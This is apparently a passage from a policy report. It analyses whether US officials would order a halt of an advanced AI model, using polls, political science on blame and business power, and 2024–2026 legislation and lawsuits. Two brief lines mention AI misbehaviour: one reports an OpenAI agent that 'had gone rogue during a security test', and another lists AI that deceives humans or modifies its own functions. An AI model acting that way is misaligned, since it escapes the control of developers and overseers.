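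The results for Republicans backed by the AI-funded groups are more informative. In the closest races, most of them lost, whichever of the two networks had backed them, according to Stan. If voters had rewarded support for AI safeguards, the Republicans backed by Public First should have done noticeably better. These candidates may not have been known for their views on AI, especially since the ads avoided the subject, but their losses fit a general swing against the party.

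The exit polls also show that opposition to data centers can be only weakly linked to how people vote. In the CBS News exit poll, 62 percent of Republicans opposed having a data center built in their community, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Most opponents of data centers voted for Democrats, but 87 percent of Democrats were opponents, so much of that pattern would exist even if nobody had switched their vote.

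Four survey researchers at the University of Massachusetts argue in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) that Republicans' connections with an unpopular industry "may have contributed" to their losses. The hedge is appropriate because their August survey of 1,000 adults measured opinions of data centers, and exit polls survey each voter only once, so neither can identify people who changed their vote. Interviewing the same voters in 2024 and 2026 could provide better evidence, as could comparing otherwise similar districts with and without a proposed data center.

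As a rough calculation, suppose that the 3 percent who named data centers as their top issue all voted Democratic, and that a third of them would otherwise have voted Republican. Then 1 percent of the electorate switched. Each switch takes a vote from one side and adds it to the other, so the Democratic margin would improve by two points, which could decide a close race. In Ohio, Brown's whole lead would have required 2.5 percent of voters to switch. The effect may have been larger there than this calculation suggests, since data centers were unusually prominent in Ohio and an issue can tip an undecided voter without being their main concern.

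### Would opponents of data centers reward a halt?

Even if data centers won Democrats a few points in some states, an official who ordered a halt probably could not count on most of those votes, because most of the people who cast them seem to have had reasons other than opposition to AI itself.

When TrueDot asked what worried voters about data centers, 23 percent chose higher electricity bills, 15 percent harms from AI, 15 percent strain on the power grid and 13 percent water use. In the Massachusetts survey, where opponents answered in their own words, 28 percent mentioned the environment and 15 percent their quality of life. Harvard's Salata Institute found that people's expectations about quality of life in their community were nearly three times as important as any other factor it measured, including electricity prices. A halt would do little about these local concerns. If a governor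 stopped a company from training its next model, a nearby data center could keep running for other customers, making as much noise and using as much power as before.

The concerns do overlap, however. In the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project*, most people weighed five or more factors when judging a data center, and AI development was among the factors covered. So some people whose main concern is their electricity bill may also be glad to see an AI company stopped. Resentment of officials might matter too. In TrueDot's survey, 28 percent said politicians not listening had affected their vote, more than the 23 percent who cited data centers themselves. An official who stood up to a powerful company could appeal to those voters, provided they saw the halt as a response to their complaints.

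Distance from the problem may limit that appeal. Stockton University found that 65 percent of New Jersey voters opposed data centers in their own town but only 40 percent opposed them nationally, a pattern that also appeared in YouGov's national poll. A halt concerns a company hundreds of miles from most voters, so it is more like the national question than the local one. The voters most likely to reward a halt are those who fear AI itself, and many of them would have supported a Democratic governor anyway.

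## How an elected official weighs a halt

An official has to decide whether to order a halt before learning how voters will react. The fifth premise of the counterweight argument is that officials notice public support for slowing AI and act on it. Research on other policies suggests that officials respond to the public but fear blame for losses more than they value credit for protecting people. A halt would cause losses that are easy to blame on whoever signed the order.

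### Whether majorities get the policies they want

The political scientist Martin Gilens collected survey questions about 1,779 possible changes in US policy between 1981 and 2002. He estimated support for each change at different income levels, then checked whether the government adopted it within four years. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Benjamin Page used these data to argue that average citizens had little or no independent influence once the analysis accounted for what affluent people and organized interest groups wanted. Even proposals that 80 percent of the public favored became policy only about 43 percent of the time.

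On this view, a governor could safely ignore a 64 percent majority only if affluent people weren't part of it, and they usually are. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When do the Rich Win?* that majorities of middle-income and high-income Americans took the same side on 89.6 percent of the policies Gilens studied. On the 185 policies that divided them, the high-income group got its way 98 times, or 53 percent, which is too close to half to rule out chance. It was better at getting new policies adopted, though. The government adopted 37 percent of the policies that only the high-income majority wanted, compared with 26 percent of those that only the middle-income majority wanted.

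Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, objects to Gilens's method. To separate the influence of rich and poor, Gilens kept only the policies on which their support differed by more than 10 points. Affluent people preferred some of these policies and poor people preferred the others. Within each set, policies with more support were more likely to pass. But the policies that poor people preferred passed less often overall and had the highest support among the poor. Combining the two sets therefore hid the relationship between poor people's support and policy, an example of Simpson's paradox.

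Enns concludes that rich and middle-income Americans agree too often for these data to show whom officials listen to. When Enns analyzed the public as a whole, both public opinion and the positions of business groups predicted which policies passed, and neither was a significantly stronger predictor.

Gilens had already answered a related argument by Enns, whose 2015 paper *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* found that policy ended up about where it would if officials represented only the middle class. In his reply, *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, Gilens argued that people who get what they want because the affluent happen to want it too have no power of their own, which becomes clear when the two groups disagree.

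A halt could be one of those occasions, since the wealthiest tenth of households owns most shares. Gilens's data can't show what would happen then, because "affluent" in the data means the 90th income percentile. Enns points out that a family at that level earned just over $155,000 in 2022, about as much as two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in a blog exchange with Enns titled *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated…"?* (2026), doubted that the correction changes the political picture much, because the truly rich probably have far more influence than the merely comfortable. Enns agreed about the truly rich. AI companies' founders and largest investors belong to that group and are the people most likely to call a governor who is considering a halt.

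### Quiet and loud issues

In a 2011 book, Pepper Culpepper, a political scientist at Oxford, compared how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulated hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. *Quiet politics* (2011), a summary of the book, reports that business elites generally got the rules they preferred. Few voters followed the subject, so politicians had little to gain by opposing the managers. The main finding, as stated in the book's concluding chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2012), is that "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

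AI is now a loud issue by this standard, but many of the decisions that lead to a halt would still be quiet. A legislature has to define which models the power covers, what evidence of danger is enough, and how quickly a company may appeal. Few voters will read those clauses, so a company could lose the public argument over whether the state should have a shutdown power and still win a definition that makes the power nearly unusable.

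Companies can also influence how much attention an issue gets. *Quiet Politics and the power of business* (Morgan and Ibsen, 2021) introduces a group of studies that treat salience as something people create, partly through businesses' own efforts to keep a subject quiet. This makes Culpepper's theory less useful for prediction, because salience may be low precisely where business is strong. Culpepper replied that quiet politics still seemed "alive and well", but accepted that populism had changed the conditions for business.

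A scandal can quickly draw public attention to an issue. Culpepper and Taeku Lee of Harvard surveyed nearly 70,000 people over almost a decade, and in some of the surveys showed respondents real news stories about corporate scandals. In an interview with Grossmann (2026), *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, Lee said that people who read the stories consistently became more supportive of regulating companies. Adding stories about individual victims made little further difference.

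Culpepper and Lee's best American example is the Dodd-Frank financial reform of 2010. Republican senators were blocking the bill when Senator Carl Levin publicly questioned Goldman Sachs executives about emails in which staff disparaged a product the bank was selling to clients. By Culpepper's account, Republican opposition collapsed within days. The senators still disliked the bill but did not want to defend Goldman Sachs on television. If an AI company's internal messages showed that it had known about a danger, its allies might be just as unwilling to defend it, and a governor could sign a halt with less opposition than usual.

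Such an opportunity may not last. In 2018 Congress loosened Dodd-Frank rules for some banks, including Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023. Scandals can also divide the public. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, left-leaning media mostly blamed weak regulation while right-leaning media blamed its founder's character, and their audiences drew different lessons. Culpepper and Lee chose their cases to show what scandals can achieve, and Lee conceded that the average effect of all scandals might be small.

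### Losses that voters can trace

Polls measure opinions that people already hold, but a politician also has to guess what opinions people would form if somebody gave them a reason. R. Douglas Arnold called these latent opinions "potential preferences" and made the politician's need to anticipate them central to *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990). According to Wikisum's *Arnold*, a set of student notes on the book, they are more likely to matter when a policy's effect is large, comes soon, happens close to home, and is publicly criticized by an "instigator".

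Layoffs after a halt would meet all four conditions. The losses would be large for the people laid off, arrive within weeks and cluster around a few cities. The halted company would be an unusually capable instigator, with lawyers, money and perhaps millions of users it could message directly. A disaster that the halt prevented would meet none of the four. The 64 percent who think AI is moving too fast could therefore matter less to an official than a much smaller group who have no opinion about the halt yet but would form one if they lost their jobs because of it.

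Arnold also stressed traceability, meaning how easily voters can link a loss or gain to one official's decision. Legislators who want to pass a painful policy try to break that link, for instance by putting the policy in a bill with hundreds of other provisions. A halt order signed by a governor is about as traceable as a government decision can be.

Some experimental evidence suggests that officials think this way. *The effect of policy traceability on legislative incentives* describes two survey experiments in which political elites considered whether voters could trace a policy, or the problem behind it, back to them. Prospective voters were indifferent to traceability, which suggests that officials may worry too much about it. But the experiments measured preferences in advance, and a voter who does not care about traceability when judging a proposal may still work out whom to blame after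 losing a job.

Evidence from real elections supports Arnold more clearly, though it concerns benefits rather than losses. Hamel's *Traceability and Mass Policy Feedback Effects* compared two jobs programs from the 1930s. The Works Progress Administration, which hired and paid workers itself, won votes for the Democrats who had created it. The Public Works Administration, which subsidized jobs at private firms, had no clear effect on the vote. If voters treat losses the same way, they will blame an official more for a halt than for a rule that leads a company to withdraw its own model.

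Voters probably respond more strongly to losses than to benefits because of loss aversion. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians therefore care more about escaping blame than about winning credit. Most of the strategies Weaver listed for avoiding blame are available to an official deciding whether to order a halt. The official could keep the question off the agenda, pass the decision to a regulator or a court, or blame a predecessor who let the danger grow. The official could also join the winning side late. A governor, for example, might wait until other states or the company's own customers had turned against the model.

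Voters do not always punish governments for imposing losses, however. The political scientists Nathalie Giger and Moira Nelson studied cuts to welfare programs, a standard example of a policy expected to lose votes, in 18 wealthy democracies. In a 2011 article, they reported that most governing parties lost no measurable share of the vote, and that liberal and religious parties gained votes, apparently because their supporters approved of the cuts. An official whose own voters want AI restrained might likewise get credit for the losses a halt imposes on the industry.

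### Prevention and the thermostat

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra tested whether voters reward politicians for preventing harm by comparing federal disaster spending with presidential election results in US counties from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparing for one, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage.

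Sean Gailmard and John Patty argue in *Preventing Prevention* (2019) that even fully rational voters may give officials little credit for prevention. Voters can see that a flood has happened, but they often can't tell whether a levee was necessary or was a favor to a contractor. A halt would raise the same suspicion, since it would help the company's competitors, some of which may have donated to the official. If voters lack information, as Gailmard and Patty argue, publishing the evidence of danger would help an official more than if they lack foresight, as in Healy and Malhotra's account.

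Voters who wanted action may also lose interest once they get it. In a 1995 article on American opinion about defense and social spending, Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat because fewer people said they wanted more spending after it rose. After a halt, many of the 74 percent who told Quinnipiac that the government does too little to regulate AI could say that it was now doing enough, or too much, without having changed their minds about AI. The official would then lose the demand for action that was supposed to provide political protection.

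Mary Layton Atkinson and colleagues found in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* (2021) that the thermostatic model describes opinion on issues that divide the parties, such as the size of government. Opinion on social equality, such as women's roles and gay rights, instead moved in one direction for decades whichever party governed. AI regulation looks more like the first kind of issue, because it concerns how much the government should do and the parties already differ over it.

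### A break-even calculation

These theories describe opposing pressures, and a simple calculation with invented numbers can show how large each would have to be. Suppose 64 percent of voters favor a halt. Another number matters just as much: 15 percent lose a job, savings or a product they rely on, and a quarter of those people stop voting for the official because of it. The official loses 0.15 × 0.25, or 3.75 percent of the electorate. To make up for this, the official needs the same number of new votes from people who favor the halt:

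0.15 × 0.25 ÷ 0.64 = 0.059

So about 5.9 percent of supporters, or one in 17, would have to switch to the official. The table changes the numbers.

| Scenario | Favor the halt | Hurt by it | Hurt voters who switch | Supporters who must switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 64% | 15% | 25% | 5.9% |
| Only people whose first choice is a stop count as supporters | 30% | 15% | 25% | 12.5% |
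| Losses stay within the company and its suppliers | 64% | 5% | 25% | 2.0% |
| A market fall doubles the number hurt | 64% | 30% | 25% | 11.7% |
| Most hurt voters blame the company | 64% | 15% | 10% | 2.3% |
| Half of hurt voters blame the official | 64% | 15% | 50% | 11.7% |
| All three numbers are unfavorable | 30% | 30% | 50% | 50% |

Halving support has the same effect as doubling the number of people hurt. Support in polls ranges from 30 to 64 percent depending on the question, a factor of about two, while the number of people hurt could plausibly vary by a factor of six. So an official with money for one more study should probably spend it on estimating how many people would be hurt.

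The calculation understates the official's political risk in two ways. First, it counts supporters of the halt who already planned to vote for the official and so can't switch. If they make up half of the halt's supporters, 11.7 percent of the other half must switch for the official to break even. Second, it leaves out voters who lose nothing from the halt but oppose it on principle. If the official loses another 1 percent of the electorate because of them, the break-even share rises from 5.9 to 7.4 percent.

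The 5.9 percent figure is high compared with the rough estimate for data centers in the midterms, in which 1 percent of the electorate switched because of the issue. That would be 1.6 percent of the supporters here. At that rate, the official would break even only if the losses stayed very small or the voters who were hurt mostly blamed someone else.

### Blame for doing nothing

Leaving the model running also carries a political risk, because a disaster could follow. If 2 percent of supporters, or 1.28 percent of the electorate, would switch to an official who ordered a halt, the official would lose a net 2.47 percent of the electorate by ordering one. If 20 percent of voters would turn against an official who left the model running and it caused a disaster, a halt would be expected to save more votes than it loses when it lowers the chance of such a disaster before the election by more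 than 2.47 ÷ 20, or about 12 percentage points. If only 10 percent of voters would turn, the halt must lower the chance by about 25 points.

Those are high thresholds for a danger that has only been forecast. A governor whose advisers put the chance of disaster at 3 percent would have a strong reason to order a halt for the public's sake, but on these numbers would still lose votes for it. If AI agents were already breaking into hospitals, the chance of serious harm might be well above the threshold. The halt would also have to reduce the danger, which it might not do if a rival were about to release a similar model.

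Politicians care about winning, though, and the average change in votes can be a poor guide to their chances. An official leading by 55 to 45 percent could lose the 2.47 percent by ordering a halt and still win. A disaster that turned away 20 percent of voters would mean certain defeat, so the halt improves this official's chances even if a disaster is unlikely. An official leading by 51 to 49 would lose by ordering the halt, but would win without it unless a disaster happened. Officials with safe leads may therefore have the best political reason to order a halt, though they least need public support for it.

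The 20 percent is the most uncertain figure, and it would depend partly on the law. If a governor has no authority over AI models, voters can hardly blame a disaster on the governor's inaction. Once a shutdown power exists, reporters will ask after a disaster why nobody used it, especially if an agency had sent a written warning. Creating the power would therefore make inaction politically riskier for every later governor, which gives some officials a reason not to want it.

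Public support for slowing AI may offset the political risk of ordering a halt most by making it riskier to ignore a warning. Few people are likely to thank an official for a disaster that never happened. But if an official ignored a warning and a disaster followed, a public that had told pollsters for years to slow AI down would probably judge that official harshly. After the BP oil spill, most Americans thought even President Obama, who suspended deepwater drilling, was too soft on the company.

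### What officials believe about voters

An official weighing a halt has to estimate public opinion, and politicians' estimates are often wrong. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron surveyed 3,765 politicians about their constituents' views on nine issues. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), they found that state legislative politicians in both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative positions, Republicans most of all. One likely reason is that Republican citizens had been especially likely to contact their legislators. If officials treat opposition to AI regulation as the conservative position, they may underestimate how many voters want regulation, particularly if most of the calls they get about it come from the industry.

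More polling might not correct this. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter offered 2,346 American legislators access to data on their own constituents' opinions. They reported in 2021 that only 11 percent looked at it, and that those who did were no more accurate afterward about what their constituents thought. If advocates send a governor's office another survey on the pace of AI, it may go unread, or be read without changing anyone's beliefs.

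Officials' views on AI have moved in the same direction as the public's. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in 2022 and another 504 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent. It rose from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats. The two groups contained different people, but chance alone could not plausibly explain an 18-point increase.

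This fits the idea that officials respond to the public, though officials and voters may simply have read the same news. Officials' expectations about specific effects of AI, such as job losses, did not change significantly between the two surveys. They seem to have become more willing to regulate for other reasons, perhaps because people had come to expect them to have a position on AI.

Hatz and colleagues also asked about 15 specific policies. Stricter data privacy rules had the most support, at 80 percent, followed by retraining for workers at risk from automation at 76 percent and rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair at 72 percent. None of the 15 was a slowdown or a halt, so it is unclear how many officials would accept either.

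More than half of the officials said they did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI, and 57 percent thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years. Within three years, local data centers had become a reason to recall city commissioners. Officials who feel uninformed are likely to rely on whoever can explain the technology, which is often the company that makes it. This reliance is one way business can keep its influence even when an issue gets a lot of public attention.

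The survey is limited as evidence on halts because local officials lack the powers of a governor or president, and its 2023 responses predate the incidents and elections of 2026. Hatz and colleagues also did not ask officials what they thought their constituents wanted, so the survey can't show whether officials misjudge public opinion on AI as they do on other issues.

### Presidents, legislators and regulators

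How an official weighs a halt depends on the office. A president answers to nearly every American whom a halt would protect, while many of the people protected by a governor's order would live in other states and couldn't vote for the governor. But a president has more to lose from a fall in the stock market, because voters hold presidents responsible for the national economy. Presidents in their second term and governors at their term limit can't be voted out, so both public support for a halt and anger over one would affect them less. They may care more about their party's prospects or their own reputation.

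Legislators have the easiest position because they would usually vote on whether to create a shutdown power and leave its use to someone else. Voting for it would please the 86 percent of likely voters who want an "off switch", and each legislator would be one of many voting for it. If the governor later used the power and people lost their jobs, legislators could hold a hearing and criticize the decision. A member whose district contains the offices of a company that could be halted has a harder choice, but could vote for the power and ask for a long appeals process.

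Appointed regulators face no election, but the people who appointed them can often dismiss them, and courts can overturn their orders. Alexander Furnas and Timothy LaPira found in a 2024 article that unelected political elites, including civil servants, overestimated how many people shared their views. Regulators deciding whether to halt a model might therefore overestimate public support for whichever choice they prefer.

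The Food and Drug Administration shows how blame can make a regulator cautious. When a drug it approved kills people, the victims can be identified and Congress holds hearings, but when it delays a drug that would have saved people, most of their families never know. So the agency has a reason to withhold approval until it is confident. An AI regulator that had to approve models before release would have the same incentive. One that could only halt models already on sale would face the opposite pressure, because customers would notice the product's disappearance at once.

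The Boeing 737 MAX was already in service when it crashed for the second time, on March 10, 2019. China grounded the plane the next day, and the European Union followed on March 12. That evening the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration said its review had found no basis for grounding the plane. It grounded the plane a day later, after Canada did, and President Trump announced the decision.

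## What officials have done so far

Since 2024, American officials have acted on public support for slowing AI, consistent with the fifth premise, but only through mild measures. Governors have signed laws that require AI companies to disclose more about safety, and Congress has refused to take away states' power to regulate AI. But by early December 2026, no American official had ordered a leading AI company to stop.

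### California's two bills

SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut their models down completely. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage. The company would have controlled this "kill switch", and the state would have had to ask a court to stop a dangerous model.

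The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute polled California voters three times that summer. Support for the bill was 59, 65 and 70 percent, and opposition never exceeded 25 percent. In the last poll, the institute described the bill as requiring safety tests and making developers liable for catastrophes if they had not taken precautions. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28 percent in favor and 46 percent against after telling respondents that small startups could face fines of tens of millions of dollars for not following orders from "state bureaucrats".

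The Chamber's question was the more misleading of the two, because few small startups spend $100 million training a model. But a governor who signed the bill would have faced advertisements that sounded much like the Chamber's question.

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He had also publicly expressed concern about a chilling effect on the state's AI industry. OpenAI, Google, Meta and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill.

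A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Wiener had left out the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing dangerous models. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom praised it for protecting the public while letting the industry thrive.

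Large majorities wanted more regulation in both years, so public opinion can't explain why Newsom vetoed one bill and signed the other. The bill had changed much more than public opinion. But public opinion may help explain why he wanted a bill to sign at all. On the day of the veto, he announced a group of experts to advise on new rules, and Wiener drew on their report for SB 53.

In November 2026, Newsom supported a state shutdown power, an apparent reversal. His last term ends in January 2027, so a successor would have to decide whether to use the power and would take the blame for any layoffs. Newsom, who has talked about running for president, could claim credit for creating the power.

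### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, by 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly. That version prohibited developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, but only after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million. Developers still have to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Hochul said the law created a common standard with California while the federal government was failing to act.

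The Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach to AI ended only days before Hochul signed the bill. A majority that large made it easy to sign some version of it, but did not save the prohibition, which hardly any voter can have known about. Culpepper's theory of quiet politics predicts this result.

### The fight over state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. A YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, found that voters opposed the idea by about three to one. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also objected. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

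The margin exaggerates how strongly senators felt. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had negotiated a weaker version with Ted Cruz, the provision's main defender in the Senate, and then abandoned the deal. Blackburn said states had to be able to protect their citizens until Congress passed its own rules on privacy and children's safety. After that the provision was bound to lose, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Public opinion still plausibly mattered, since it matched the position of governors and attorneys general of both parties. Following it also required very little of senators, who only had to leave existing laws alone.

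By November, Republican lawmakers were again circulating similar language (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). When that attempt failed too, President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The privacy group EPIC has contested every such federal move since then and argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

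In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a compromise federal framework for AI that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that a leading House Democrat undercut the draft within a week, and describes a party split between compromise and sweeping regulation.

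### Trump's refusal to slow down

In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, President Trump rejected the idea at least three times in two weeks. On September 13 he said "we can put guardrails" but that "negative forces" were warning of "things that won't happen", Superville and Tang reported. At the United Nations on September 22, he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. On September 26 he said the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" because it was leading China "by a lot", and compared fears about AI to climate change and other supposed hoaxes (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026)).

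AP-NORC was conducting its poll that same week. *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that 67 percent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, in addition to the 64 percent who thought AI was developing too fast. Some of them must disapprove of nearly everything Trump does, so the 67 percent doesn't only measure opinion on the slowdown. Few people in the poll thought either party had an advantage on AI, which made the issue less dangerous for Republicans than the disapproval figure suggests.

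Public opinion evidently didn't move Trump, perhaps because he cannot run again and only about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Voters' low expectations may also have played a part. In May, two-thirds of Americans told CBS News that government policy probably or certainly would not ensure that AI is used appropriately, so a politician may lose little support by disappointing them.

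Trump has been less absolute in practice than in his speeches. In June, his administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. This slowed one company's product without an order that anyone could blame for layoffs.

### Bills to pause AI or shut it down

On September 23, Senator Sanders and Representative Casar introduced the most far-reaching AI bill in Congress. It would ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. It would also ban systems with "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving humans, modifying their own functions, or helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The bill would pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a model and get the department's approval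 before releasing it to the public.

Pausing AI by law had few prominent defenders outside the left of the Democratic Party. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, as saying that the sponsors "deserve credit" but that "a more measured approach is necessary". Representative Ro Khanna, a progressive Democrat, responded that week by calling for an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards. Casar said that some people, including in the tech industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The proposal was far more popular in a Data for Progress poll than in Congress. More than two-thirds of likely voters had backed it when the pollster described it to them.

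The AI Kill Switch Act comes closer to a halt as defined here. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had gone rogue during a security test. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm (Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The power would apply in a "loss-of-control scenario", which *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes as a model taking a risky action its developer did not intend.

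That definition is broad because models often do unintended things, and much would depend on how officials interpret "risky". It also excludes models that do exactly what their developers want. Kill-switch bills were still in committee at the end of the year, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

An earlier bipartisan bill, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would have barred companies from deploying advanced AI systems unless they took part in testing by the Department of Energy. The Senate never voted on it.

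Governors have gone further on data centers. Keisha Lance Bottoms of Georgia and Hannah Pingree of Maine, both elected in November, have called for a pause in construction, Ruddock reports. Pingree's predecessor, Janet Mills, vetoed a popular statewide moratorium in April 2026 because it did not exempt a project in a town that had lost its paper mill and hoped for new jobs.

### What the incoming Congress has promised

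Democrats, who take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, have announced a long list of AI bills. Trahan plans to require independent experts to test leading models against safety standards, and to make clear that companies can be liable for harm their systems cause. Chuck Schumer, the expected Senate majority leader, wants to protect consumers from energy costs linked to data centers. Casar wants AI executives to testify under oath. Zoe Lofgren, who hopes to chair the House Science Committee, spoke of "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation", according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026).

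None of these plans would stop a company, even though Democratic leaders had talked before the election about slowing AI. In September Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, called on television for urgent action to slow AI development. Benson (2026) pointed out in a hostile article, *Jeffries demands Congress rush to regulate AI*, that Jeffries named no bill. Sanders still wants a pause, and told CNN after the midterms that people in the Senate were "beginning to wake up".

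Democrats can expect stiff opposition from the White House, according to *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats could also attach AI rules to routine bills that Congress has to pass every year. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition and that the chance of legislation was "much higher" than people expect.

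The most likely results are testing and liability rules, which are closer than a pause to what voters say they want. In a June poll by the AI Policy Institute, voters preferred mandatory standards to a ban by three to one.

### A lawsuit to stop five companies

On November 12, Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. The four nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, which no elected official had done. Existing products could presumably stay on sale, so the order would be milder for customers than withdrawing a model, but it would cover most of the leading American developers at once.

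The nonprofits are suing under California's unfair competition law, arguing that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems that AI agents have broken into. They also say they had to divert money and staff from other work to deal with these dangers (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They need to show such a loss because the law lets private plaintiffs sue only if they have lost money or property. The complaint quotes the companies' own warnings about AI, so the executives who said it could destroy humanity may have to explain in court why they kept building it.

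Only seven weeks earlier, the Alliance for Secure AI had said the Sanders bill was not measured enough. Public Citizen had spent the year collecting polls to persuade lawmakers, and its announcement, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), suggests that it no longer relies on that approach alone. Judges are supposed to ignore polls, so public support can't help the plaintiffs much. It could still help an official who privately welcomed a stop and could let a court take the blame for it.

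### Why disclosure rules pass and stops do not

The table sets each measure against the poll closest to it in subject and date.

| Measure | Could it stop a model? | Closest poll | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Yes, through a court | 59–70% in favor | Vetoed |
| Ten-year block on state AI laws, 2025 | No, it would have blocked state limits | About 3 to 1 against | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
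| SB 53, 2025 | No | 69% say government does too little (Quinnipiac) | Signed |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | Only before the amendments | 8 in 10 prefer a careful approach (Balara) | Signed without that clause |
| AI Kill Switch Act, 2026 | Yes, by federal order | 86% want an "off switch" (AI Policy Institute) | In committee |
| Sanders–Casar bill, 2026 | Yes, all advanced development | More than two-thirds in favor | No vote |

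The measures that failed had about as much support in the polls as the ones that succeeded, but they were much more likely to include a power to stop a model. Six cases are too few to prove a rule, and the two federal bills from 2026 may still pass in some form. But in both California and New York, the governor accepted the disclosure rules and rejected the part that could have kept a model off the market.

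One explanation is that officials lack the legal authority to order a halt. This is largely true of governors, and the federal review of new models is voluntary. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, argue that officials could use existing laws against the companies. Such laws might support an investigation or a lawsuit more easily than an immediate shutdown. The Trump administration has been willing to hurt a leading AI company. In February 2026 it told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The lack of authority is also partly a choice, since Newsom vetoed a bill that would have provided some and most members of Congress haven't asked for any.

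Officials may also sincerely believe that a halt is wrong. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump and his allies dismiss the safety concerns as overblown or self-serving. It is hard to tell whether Trump is sincere, since a president who wants high share prices and friendly donors would take the same position. The timing is some evidence that he is, because he kept defending rapid development weeks before an election in which Republican candidates were suffering for their links to data centers, when he could easily have made a vague promise to slow down. Sincere belief is a weaker explanation for Newsom, who came to support a shutdown power a little over two years after vetoing SB 1047.

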